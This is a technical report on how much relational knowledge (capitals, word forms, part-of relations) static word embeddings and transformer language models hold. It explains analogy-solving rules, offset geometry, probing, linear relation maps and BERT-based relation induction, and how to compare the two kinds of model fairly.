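# Do language models hold more relational knowledge than static word embeddings, and how to compare them fairly

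## The question and the two kinds of model

Relational knowledge is information about how things are related, such as that Paris is the capital of France, that a finger is part of a hand, or that *walked* is the past tense of *walk*. Computer models of language learn a good deal of it from plain text. Static word embeddings such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText, released between 2013 and 2016, give each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers). Pre-trained language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama instead compute a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the surrounding text. Since 2019 researchers have asked how much more relational knowledge the language models hold, and have reached conflicting answers, largely because they compared the two kinds of model in different ways.

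### Relations and triples

A relation is a link that holds between the members of many pairs. For example, capital-of holds for (Paris, France), (Tokyo, Japan) and (Canberra, Australia). A triple represents one such fact as a subject, relation and object, as in (Paris, capital-of, France). Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, formally define a triple as any element (s, r, o) of E × R × E, where E is a set of entities and R is a set of relation types. The order of subject and object matters because France is not the capital of Paris.

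Test sets mix relations of very different kinds, and four families recur.

| Family | What the link concerns | Two example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | forms of a word | (walk, walked), (quick, quickly) |
| Lexical | meanings of words | (finger, hand), (sparrow, bird) |
| Encyclopedic | facts one could look up | (Paris, France), (Japan, yen) |
| Commonsense | everyday experience | (umbrella, rain), (doctor, hospital) |

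This grouping roughly follows *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT* (Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2020), the paper that opened the debate. The boundaries between the families are loose. That paper counts the colours of things as encyclopedic, while *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) puts (banana, yellow) under common sense. The families are still worth separating because text expresses them differently. Spelling alone reveals much of a morphological relation. Text often states encyclopedic facts outright, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but rarely states common-sense ones, such as that umbrellas are for rain.

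### How static word vectors get their numbers

Word2vec, from Google, learns by guessing at neighbours. It comes in two variants, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced: CBOW predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word, v for its role in the middle and u for its role as a neighbour. The probability of seeing neighbour c near word w is

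p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(x) · v(w)),

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Training nudges the vectors so that the neighbours that really occur become more probable.

That sum takes a lot of computation, since a vocabulary may hold anything from a hundred thousand to ten million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore replaced it with an easier task, negative sampling. For each true neighbour, the program draws between 2 and 20 random words, depending on the size of the corpus, and adjusts the vectors to tell the neighbour from the random words. Nobody gave the program explicit information about relations, such as what a capital is, yet when Mikolov and colleagues plotted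 the vectors for countries and their capitals, the pairs lay in a regular pattern.

GloVe, from Stanford, counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table X in which X(i, j) is the number of times word j occurs near word i. Their example is *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as probable. For *water*, which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratios thus pick out the words that tell ice from steam, and Pennington and colleagues wanted differences between vectors to reproduce them. This leads to the condition

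v(i) · u(j) + a(i) + b(j) ≈ log X(i, j),

with a and b as correction terms for each word. Subtract the line for *steam* from the line for *ice* and, up to those corrections, the logarithm of the ratio is what remains. Training minimises the squared error of this equation over all word pairs that occur together. It gives less weight to pairs with fewer than 100 co-occurrences, whose counts are noisy, and caps the weight of the very common ones.

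Both methods start by treating *walk* and *walked* as unrelated symbols and can learn the connection only from the corpus. Facebook's fastText, described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016), cuts each word into all its runs of three to six letters, gives each run a vector, and adds these vectors up. With runs of three, *where* becomes <wh, whe, her, ere and re>, plus a piece for the whole word; the angle brackets mark the word's beginning and end. Words that share runs therefore share part of their vectors, and even a word absent from the training text gets a vector. On Czech analogy questions about grammatical forms, accuracy rose from 53% with plain skip-gram to 78% with fastText, but on English questions about meaning it fell from 78.5% to 77.8%.

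These models also differ in their training text. The widely used small GloVe file was trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire and covers 400,000 words. The standard word2vec file was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and has 3 million entries, some of them phrases such as *New York*. Researchers still update static vectors. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new ones on text up to 2024, partly because the old vectors had no entry for *covid*.

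### How language models work

In this report, a language model is a transformer pre-trained on a large corpus to predict words. A transformer is a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. Masked models such as BERT are trained to predict words hidden from a passage, using the text on both sides. Causal models such as GPT-2 and Llama are trained to predict the next word from only the text before it. Neither kind of training needs human labels, because the text already contains the words to be predicted.

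When asked for a fact, a causal model can produce an answer of any length. The answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. BERT fills a given number of blanks, so the tester has to decide in advance how many tokens the answer has.

Those pieces are tokens, and a language model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of them, far fewer than a GloVe file has entries. Frequent words have their own token, while rarer words are split into several. Names are split the most. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fed about 77,000 names of places and historical figures to Pythia, an open family of language models, which split 97% of them into more than one token, with a median of three. By contrast, static embeddings store each word in their vocabulary whole and, except for fastText, have no vector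 for any other word.

Each token begins as a fixed vector from a lookup table, so at layer 0 a language model is itself a static embedding, though of word pieces. Every later layer updates the vector through attention, which mixes in information from the other tokens in view, and then through further computation on the result. The vector for a token after a given layer is its hidden state. As Barenholtz points out, *sharp* has the same static vector in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*, but its hidden states in a transformer can differ. For a name of several tokens, researchers commonly read the hidden state of the last one, because in a causal model that is the first position with the whole name in view. Hidden states are also larger, with up to 4,096 numbers per token in the models Barenholtz tested, compared with 300 in the usual static vectors.

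### Three ways to "contain" a relation

The claim that a model contains the capital-of relation can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model gives the right answer when asked. It can mean that a probe (a small classifier or regression trained for the purpose) can recover the answer from the model's vectors. Or it can mean that the model uses the information in its own computation, so that changing the information would change the output.

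An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues shows that a fact can be readable from a model's hidden state without determining its output. They gave GPT-J, an open causal model with 6 billion parameters, a prompt that stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J continued with *Oslo*. They then took the hidden state at the last mention of *England* and applied a linear map for the capital relation, which they had estimated from the model's derivatives on a handful of example pairs. The map typically put *London* among its top three answers. Over 11,891 similarly misleading prompts about many relations, the model's own first choice was correct 2% of the time, while the first choice read from the hidden state was correct 54% of the time.

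The gap persists with straight questions, which don't push the model to repeat a falsehood as the bait arguably does. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and measured how often each ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A classifier on the hidden states ranked answers better than any score they computed from the models' output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The improvement ranged from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. These results call for some caution because the classifier was trained on about 2,000 questions covering the same four relations, while the scores from output probabilities used no such training.

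A model can also answer correctly when a probe fails to recover the answer from its hidden state. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers on that relation from the company's hidden state. A probe may therefore fail only because it is too simple.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish. As Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a probe is trained separately from the model it is applied to, so a good probe score is a correlation and doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's word predictions change. A high probe score for a property did not guarantee that removing it changed the predictions. Hernandez and colleagues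 instead shifted the hidden state for *Miles Davis* in the direction that their map associates with *guitar*, and checked whether the model then predicted *guitar* where it had predicted *trumpet*.

For static vectors, the distinctions partly disappear. A table of numbers computes nothing, so it can't use knowledge, and nobody can question it in words. Researchers must first choose a rule, such as "take the nearest vector to this sum", or train a classifier, and the score then depends on both the vectors and the method. To compare this score with a language model's, they have to decide which of the three senses of holding knowledge to test in the model.

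### The question as first put, and why chatbots do not answer it

In a paper first circulated in 2019, Bouraoui and colleagues called it unclear to what extent models such as BERT "capture relational knowledge beyond what is already captured by standard word embeddings". Word vectors already had a reputation for holding relations. But earlier that year, in *Relational Word Embeddings*, Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019), two of whom also worked on the BERT paper, had judged the relational information in word vectors far more limited than the information about the attributes of single words. Bouraoui and colleagues then tested BERT against word2vec and GloVe on deciding whether a word pair belongs to a relation.

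Seven years later, chatbots can answer far more factual questions than anyone could answer using GloVe embeddings. This doesn't settle the question, because the two differ in nearly every way, and we can't tell from the chatbots' better performance alone which difference is responsible.

Static embeddings and language models are trained on different amounts of text. Dolma, an open corpus for training language models, holds 3 trillion tokens, and the largest of the new GloVe models from Carlson and colleagues was trained on 220 billion of them, about 7%. No training method could have drawn a fact from the smaller corpus if the fact never appears there. The models also differ in size. A static embedding with 400,000 words and 300 numbers per word has 120 million numbers, while a small Llama has 7 billion. The language model is not always larger, since the Google News embeddings have 900 million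 numbers and the bigger of the two original BERTs has about 340 million. Their vocabularies differ too, so a question about a rare town may be easy to pose to one model and impossible to pose to the other.

People also query the two kinds of model differently. They give a chatbot a full sentence, often after it has been trained further to answer questions, while they query static vectors with arithmetic. Wording alone can change a language model's answer considerably. In an example from Bouraoui and colleagues, BERT completed "Recessions are caused by" with *inflation*, but with *stress* when they inserted the word *often*. Safavi and Koutra trace much of the disagreement in this literature to such choices, since each study judges models by its own standard of what they should "know".

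Beyond ranking models, the answer matters mainly for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers often train a probe on a language model's hidden states and, if it works, conclude that the model represents whatever the probe predicts. But the probe may rely on simpler information. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the vectors reveal the word's identity. Static vectors offer a check because they encode only which words each word tends to appear with. Barenholtz applies that check to several prominent findings, including the claim that language models hold maps and timelines of the world. If the same information can be read from static vectors, a successful probe is not evidence of a representation that only a language model could build. The model may still have built one, but showing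 this requires a test that static vectors fail or an intervention on the model itself.

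## How each kind of model carries a relation

Researchers must choose a rule to read a relation from static word vectors. Since 2013, the usual rule has relied on the vector offset, which is the difference between two words' vectors, such as *Paris* minus *France*. A language model does not need such a rule because the prompt specifies the relation.

### From an example pair to an answer

An analogy question gives one complete pair and half of another, such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?" Here a and a* are the complete pair (France, Paris), b is the third word (Japan) and x is a candidate answer. Each rule below scores every word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring word is the answer.

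| Rule | Score of candidate x |
|---|---|
| Offset similarity | cos(a* − a, x − b) |
| 3CosAdd | cos(x, a* − a + b) |
| 3CosMul | cos(x, a*) · cos(x, b) / (cos(x, a) + ε) |
| 3CosAvg | cos(x, b + the average of a* − a over many pairs) |
| LRCos | P(x belongs to the target class) · cos(x, b) |

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

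Offset similarity tests the idea most directly by comparing the step from b to x with the step from a to a*. 3CosAdd, the standard rule, adds the known step to b and picks the word nearest the result. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that 3CosAdd amounts to adding and subtracting three cosines, so one large term can outweigh the others. Their 3CosMul multiplies and divides the cosines instead. Linzen (2016) compared the two in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* and found that 3CosMul scored about 3 percentage points higher.

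The last two rules, which Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka introduced in 2016, need many example pairs. LRCos does not use an offset. It trains a logistic regression on the examples to recognize capitals, then picks a word that the regression classes as a likely capital and that lies close to *Japan*.

The choice of rule greatly affects the score. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) tested all five rules on BATS, an analogy test with 40 relations of 50 pairs each. The same GloVe vectors scored 15% with offset similarity, 35% with 3CosAdd and 49% with LRCos.

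A small invented example shows how 3CosAdd works. Suppose that each word has only three numbers, which are high for French things, Japanese things and cities respectively. *France* is (5, 1, 1), *Paris* is (5, 1, 2) and *Japan* is (1, 5, 1). The offset from France to Paris is (0, 0, 1), and adding it to Japan gives the target (1, 5, 2). If *Tokyo* is (2, 4, 4), its cosine with the target is

(1·2 + 5·4 + 2·4) / (√30 · √36) = 30 / 32.9 = 0.91.

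The other words follow in the same way.

| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with the target | Cosine with *Japan* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | (1, 5, 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tokyo | (2, 4, 4) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ottawa | (2, 1, 4) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Paris | (5, 1, 2) | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| France | (5, 1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.41 |

*Tokyo* is much closer to the target than *Ottawa*, but the closest word is *Japan* itself. 3CosAdd gives the right answer here only because testers customarily exclude the three question words from the candidates. The last column shows a further problem, which is that once *Japan* is excluded, *Tokyo* would win even without the offset because it is the remaining word most similar to *Japan*.

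### What leaving out the question words does to the score

Both problems occur in real embeddings. Linzen tested word2vec vectors on Mikolov and colleagues' 14 categories of analogy questions. When he allowed any word as an answer, the nearest word to the target was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, so at most 2% of answers were correct. When he excluded the three question words, average accuracy was 60%.

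Linzen argues that a heuristic built into the solver can't count as evidence about the geometry of the vectors, even though the exclusion is a reasonable rule for solving analogies, since a person would not answer "Japan" either. He therefore proposed some baselines. The simplest ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It averaged about 24% accuracy and reached 70% on plurals, because the nearest word to *banana* is often *bananas*. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time on plurals.

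That still leaves 36 points that the baseline doesn't explain, so offsets do contribute, but accuracy alone makes it hard to tell how much. Linzen compared three sets of word2vec vectors trained with different window sizes, meaning the number of neighbouring words used in training. The set with the narrowest window had the lowest accuracy, 53%, but the largest lead over the baseline, 42 points, which makes it the best evidence of consistent offsets among the three.

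Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explained the problem with a short piece of algebra. Write o(a) for a* − a and o(b) for b* − b. Leaving aside the vectors' lengths, the score that 3CosAdd gives the correct answer b* is

(b + o(a)) · b* = b · b* + o(a) · o(b) + o(a) · b.

Only the middle term measures whether the two offsets agree. The first term measures how similar Japan and Tokyo are, and the last doesn't involve the answer. On BATS, with the Google News vectors, the first term was large, and the middle term was always positive but almost always smaller than the first. This fits a 2017 finding by Rogers, Drozd and Li that analogy scores rise with the similarity of the two words in a pair.

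Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, unlike the short offsets in the invented example above. The question word can still score higher than the correct answer because the offsets don't point in similar enough directions. Roughly, b scores higher than b* whenever the similarity between the two offsets is smaller than the cosine distance between b and b*.

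Offsets can also agree somewhat even when the vectors don't encode the relation. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every line from a country to a capital will point in broadly the same direction, including the line from France to Beijing. To control for this, Fournier and colleagues re-paired the words of each relation at random and checked whether the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their measure is 0.5 if there is no difference and 1 if the two groups separate completely. Several popular embeddings passed this stricter test on the BATS relations, so the vectors do hold relational information even though the standard test measures it badly. A simpler precaution is to report scores with and without the exclusion, as *Sentence Analogies* (2020) does for 3CosAdd and 3CosMul.

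### Why some offsets line up

Parallel offsets in word2vec and GloVe must come from the statistics of which words occur together. The usual explanation starts from pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ],

which is positive if the words w and c occur near each other more often than chance would produce. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec with negative sampling approximates a table of these values. The dot product of the word vector v(w) and the neighbour vector u(c) comes close to PMI(w, c) minus a constant.

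Now suppose that *king* and *queen* differ in the company they keep exactly as *man* and *woman* do. For every neighbour c,

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman).

These are the same kind of ratios that GloVe's designers wanted their vectors to reproduce. Taking logarithms gives

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c).

If the vectors reproduce the PMI table, then v(king) − v(queen) and v(man) − v(woman) have the same dot product with every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors also span the whole space, the two offsets are equal.

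Real text satisfies the condition only roughly. According to Allen and Hospedales's *Analogies Explained* (2019), the analogy holds when *king* and *woman* together predict about the same neighbours as *queen* and *man* together. Any remaining difference adds error to the vectors, as does statistical dependence between the words in each set.

This leaves open why the ratios should match in the first place, and why a few hundred numbers per word are enough when the full table has as many columns as the vocabulary has words. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, answer both questions with a simple model of language. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, coded as +1 or −1, and each attribute influences the word's neighbours independently of the others. If α(i, k) is attribute k of word i, the model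 implies

PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ [ η(k) · (α(i, k) + α(j, k)) + γ(k) · α(i, k) · α(j, k) ],

where the sum runs over the attributes and η(k) and γ(k) are numbers that describe how strongly attribute k acts. Switching word i from feminine to masculine changes only the terms for that attribute. The size of the change depends on the neighbour j, but it does not depend on whether word i is royal. The step from *queen* to *king* is therefore the same as the step from *woman* to *man*. In this model the vectors need only about one number per attribute, which is why short vectors suffice.

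In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from a corpus the direct co-occurrences of the word pairs that make up a relation, and the analogies still worked. The model also explains this odd result, because the deleted entries are a tiny part of the co-occurrence table and the attributes still shape all the others. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and found little loss of accuracy. So a capital-of offset mostly reflects general differences between the words that appear near capitals and those that appear near countries, rather than sentences in which Paris and France appear together.

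The model is deliberately simplified. It leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and assumes that attributes are independent. Still, it predicts that an offset should work for relations in which the two words always differ by the same few attributes. Gender and verb tense fit this description, and the relation between a country and its capital fits it fairly well.

### Relations that no single offset fits

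A single offset cannot represent many relations exactly, whatever the corpus. If an offset r represented a relation perfectly, every true pair would satisfy v(object) = v(subject) + r. When several subjects share an object, as Chicago and Springfield share Illinois, the equation gives the subjects the same vector. When one subject has several objects, as a doctor can work in a hospital or a surgery, it gives the objects the same vector. Many-to-many relations have both problems. For a symmetric relation such as synonymy, the equation must hold from *big* to *large* and from *large* to *big*, so r must be zero and the relation reduces to similarity.

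A predicted vector only needs to land close to the answer, so word embeddings can still score well on many-to-one relations when going from the many to the one. Linzen measured an accuracy of 69% from US cities to states. When he reversed the questions, so that the answer was one particular city in the state, accuracy fell to 17%, although the offsets were the same apart from their sign. Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy for common capitals, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has one capital. The density of a word's neighbourhood therefore matters as well as the logic of the relation, because the right answer is easy to miss among many similar words.

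The GloVe vectors that Mahajan and colleagues tested with 3CosAdd scored 72% on inflected forms in BATS, such as plurals, but only 6% on meaning relations, such as synonyms and parts of things. The low score shows that a single offset is a poor way to recover meaning relations, but a more flexible method might still find the information in the vectors.

### How a language model recalls an attribute

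Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a good model predicts *trumpet*. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises research by Meng, Geva and others between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that this happens roughly as follows.

1. In the early and middle layers, information about Miles Davis accumulates in the hidden state at the last token of his name. Much of it comes from the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. The hidden state comes to reflect that he played the trumpet, where he was born and much else.
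2. Attention carries information about the relation, here from the words *plays the*, to the position just before the answer.
3. At that position, attention and feed-forward blocks bring in the attribute that fits the relation, and the model turns the result into a prediction.

Later studies found several mechanisms that add up, so the steps are less cleanly separated than a list makes them look.

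In a causal model, each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at *Davis* is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in". Like a static vector, it has to serve every question about its subject, and the model selects one attribute afterwards.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) formalized this account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Given N subjects and R relations, with one correct answer for each subject-relation pair, they prove that a transformer with a single attention layer can store all N · R facts using vectors whose length grows only with R · log N. Each subject's vector is a sum of parts, one for each relation, and the feed-forward block selects the part for the relation in the query.

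Ordinary training produced a similar solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on 4,096 invented subjects with random facts, then froze everything except the subject vectors. They then assigned new random facts and computed subject vectors to match. The frozen selector retrieved many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned how to select an attribute, not just a list of answers. When they made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if a model asked for someone's birthplace had given their profession.

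Real models are much deeper and real facts are not random, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory on five pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. For each relation, they trained a linear probe on hidden states at the last token of the subject's name. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's position among all tokens in the vocabulary. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The best layer was usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the network.

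For people, the score was already 0.44 at layer 0, so the static vector for the last fragment of a name contained a good deal of information about the person. A surname may suggest a native language, for example. The layers raised the score by another 0.25, which is the better estimate of what contextual processing adds. The probes show only that the attributes are readable. Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the selector works as described in their small transformers, but not in the pre-trained ones.

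### Linear maps from subject to object

If the attributes are there to be read, how complicated is the reading? The linear maps with which Hernandez and colleagues read *London* from GPT-J's hidden state are the simplest possibility beyond a fixed offset. Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. For a given relation, they approximate the whole computation in between as

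o ≈ β · W · s + b,

where W is a matrix and b a vector. W comes from the model's own derivatives: it records how much each number in o changes when one changes each number in s slightly. They average W and b over eight example subjects. The factor β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the fact that these local slopes understate the change between one subject and another.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that such derivatives can be computed for any differentiable function, so W exists whether or not the relation is linear. The evidence for linearity is that a map estimated from eight subjects also works for others. Hernandez and colleagues measured this as faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. They kept only the facts the model got right, so faithfulness is effectively accuracy,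 which is also how *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it. For edits such as the one from *trumpet* to *guitar*, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards to find the change to s, then counted how often the model gave the intended answer.

| Relation (GPT-J) | Map agrees with the model | Edit produces the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
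| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

The ranges cover different wordings of the prompt, which made little difference. For 48% of the 47 relations, the maps reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects. They did worst on relations such as company to chief executive, where the answers tend to be names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a linear code at a single layer to represent.

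Two of the controls bear on the comparison with static vectors. Applying the same method to the subject's vector at layer 0 gave much lower agreement, so the processing in the earlier layers is necessary. The second control replaced W with a plain addition, o ≈ s + b, which is the language-model counterpart of the word2vec offset. It also did much worse and was not enough for most relations.

Additions of this kind do occur elsewhere in the computation. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-Style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capitals and forming past tenses. They found that a key step was often a simple addition by a feed-forward block, which moved the hidden state at the answer position from *Poland* towards *Warsaw*. The same added vector had a similar effect for other countries.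 This is compatible with the failure of plain addition in the other study, which used one addition to cover the whole route from the subject's position to the final prediction. Merullo and colleagues looked at a late stage, after the model had already brought the country to the answer position.

### New evidence on linear maps and on where the relation comes from

The derivative method may understate how much is linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities a model gives its answers when asked about a sentence's tense, language, subjectivity or truth. The probe received only the hidden state for the sentence, without the question. For tense and truth, the probe's choices matched those of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with an F1 score above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. For language, the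 score was 0.98 with Llama but 0.62 with Gemma. The derivative method came close to the probe only for truth.

These results conflict less than they may seem to. The probe was trained on thousands of sentences and chose among 2 to 20 answers, while the derivative method used a small sample and needed a different prompt. Valer and colleagues also tested properties of whole sentences, which are easier to predict than the name of a chief executive. Still, their result shows that a failed derivative map is weak evidence against a linear code. Ravfogel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for ordinary facts, using larger training sets. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, their linear probes predicted the correct first token in 53–55% of cases, against 14–18% for the majority baseline.

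Regularities in a language model can take the form of a similar layout rather than a shared direction or a simple map. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared 18 terms for states of water, such as *icy water* and *steam*, with temperatures in degrees Celsius inside Gemma-2-2B. They represented each concept by the average difference in hidden states between texts that express it and texts that don't. The step from *icy water* to *boiling water* was nearly at right angles to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, and the average cosine over all such pairs of steps was 0.07, so offset similarity would detect almost nothing. But when two steps between water terms were similar, the corresponding steps between temperatures tended to be similar too. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the labels were shuffled.

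The probes described so far read attributes of the subject. Popovič and Färber asked where the model carries the relation itself. They gave four Llama and Qwen models a text with blanks for the two names, let each model fill in the text, and stopped just before the second name. They then trained a linear probe on five examples of each of five relations to identify which one the text expressed. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

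| What the probe received | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Output of each attention head separately | 90–91% |
| Complete attention state | 75–87% |
| Attention output from the subject's last token only, by head | 65% |

The subject's token provides a fair clue to the relation, perhaps because a film is more likely to have a director than a mother. Most of the remaining signal comes from the rest of the text, which states the relation. When Popovič and Färber raised the number of candidate relations to 16, results varied widely by relation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score was 99% for the relation linking a star to its constellation and 40% for part-of. Probes did worse on relations with many possible objects and on relations whose pairs are also linked in other ways. These correlations fit Hernandez and colleagues' guess about large sets of answers, but they don't establish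 the cause.

### One ranking for every question

A static embedding gives each pair of words one similarity, so the words nearest to *Paris* rank in the same order whether the question is about its country, its river or its mayor. Restricting the answers to countries removes the other words but doesn't reorder the countries. Making the ranking depend on the relation requires a separate offset, classifier or map, and each of these requires example pairs.

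A language model gets the relation from the prompt. "The capital of Australia is" and "The largest city in Australia is" contain the same country but should lead to different answers, without any examples. An example pair specifies a relation less precisely. France and Paris fit both capital-of and largest-city-of, so 3CosAdd cannot determine from that pair whether the answer for Australia should be Canberra or Sydney. Averaging over more pairs removes the ambiguity if some of them, such as Canada and Ottawa, fit only one of the two relations.

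The contrast is weaker when researchers read a language model's hidden states directly. They bypass the part of the model that selects the attribute, so they have to supply a map for each relation, as they would for GloVe. A full linear map is also far larger than an offset. For vectors of 300 numbers, an offset has 300 numbers and a full linear map with its added vector has 90,300. For GPT-J's hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the map has almost 17 million. A probe with that many adjustable numbers can learn much from its training examples, so a higher score than that of a GloVe offset does not by itself show that the hidden states hold more relational knowledge. The map from derivatives is a partial exception because it describes a computation the model already performs, whereas a static embedding's map can only come from labelled pairs.

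Many published comparisons mix these arrangements. For instance, some give BERT a sentence that names the relation but rank GloVe's answers only by their similarity to the subject. The difference in scores then reflects both what the two models learned from text and the fact that only BERT was given the relation.

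## Deciding whether a word pair belongs to a relation

Bouraoui and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing both kinds of model on the same task, relation induction. The task is to decide whether a new pair, such as (Rome, Italy), belongs to the same relation as some example pairs, such as (Paris, France) and (Tokyo, Japan). The task doesn't name the relation, so BERT and the word vectors both depend on the examples.

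### Three collections of word pairs

The pairs come from three collections that many later studies also use. The Google analogy set, which Mikolov and colleagues released with word2vec in 2013, has 14 relations with 20 to 70 pairs each. Nine concern word forms and five concern meaning. Much of the set is about geography. Two of the five meaning relations link countries to capitals, and Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka calculated in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016) that these two supply 57% of the analogy questions about meaning.

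Gladkova and colleagues built BATS to be more balanced. Its 40 relations, each with 50 word pairs, form four groups of ten: inflection (strong, stronger), derivation (life, lifeless), lexical relations (car, engine) and encyclopedic relations (fox, den). It is also much harder, as the GloVe vectors they trained scored 80% on the Google analogy questions but only 28.5% on BATS.

DiffVec is the largest of the three, with 12,458 triples. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, assembled it from older test sets, dictionaries and a web list of collective nouns. They list 15 types of relation, each with 58 to 3,583 pairs. Bouraoui and colleagues count 36 relations because they count subtypes, such as cause and effect or instrument and goal, separately. DiffVec supplies most of the commonsense relations in their experiment.

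The DiffVec paper also showed why the choice of false pairs matters. Vylomova and colleagues trained a classifier on word2vec offsets and then added random word pairs to the test. For the part-of relation, only 13% of the pairs it accepted were correct, and its mistakes included (series, radio). They then added false pairs to the training data, made by reversing true pairs or by matching a subject with the wrong object. After this change, 95% of the accepted pairs were correct, but the share of true pairs the classifier found fell from 96% to 84%.

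### How BERT judged a pair

Bouraoui and colleagues did not write templates by hand. Their method has five steps for each relation.

1. Search English Wikipedia for sentences that contain both words of an example pair, at most 15 words apart. Removing the two words turns a sentence into a template.
2. Discard most of the templates. "Paris Hilton arrived in France today" contains both words but has nothing to do with capitals. As a quick check, they blanked out one word at a time and counted how many of BERT's top guesses appeared among the example subjects or objects. They kept the best 1,000 templates.
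3. Rank these more carefully. They put every example pair (s, t) into each template φ, again with one word blanked out, and computed

   score(φ) = Σ ( [s is among BERT's top guesses for φ(?, t)] + [t is among BERT's top guesses for φ(s, ?)] ),

   where each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. They tried keeping the best 50, the best 100 or all 1,000.
4. Fill the templates with true and false pairs and fine-tune BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERTs, to tell them apart. The false pairs are of the two kinds that Vylomova and colleagues had used. The classifier reads the hidden state of a special token at the start of the input.
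5. Put a new pair into every template and combine the resulting probabilities. One variant follows the single most confident template, and the other compares the sum of all the probabilities with a threshold.

Step 4 is needed because BERT can fill a blank with a word that fits well even when the resulting statement is false. When Bouraoui and colleagues gave BERT a sentence with a blank for the place whose capital is Macintosh, *Apple* was among the top predictions.

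Some of the surviving templates state the relation directly, while others give only indirect evidence. One capital-of template describes Jefferson living in one place while serving as American Minister to another. This is evidence because embassies are usually in capitals. The method judges a new pair without using any sentence that mentions it, so any specific knowledge about Rome and Italy must come from BERT's training.

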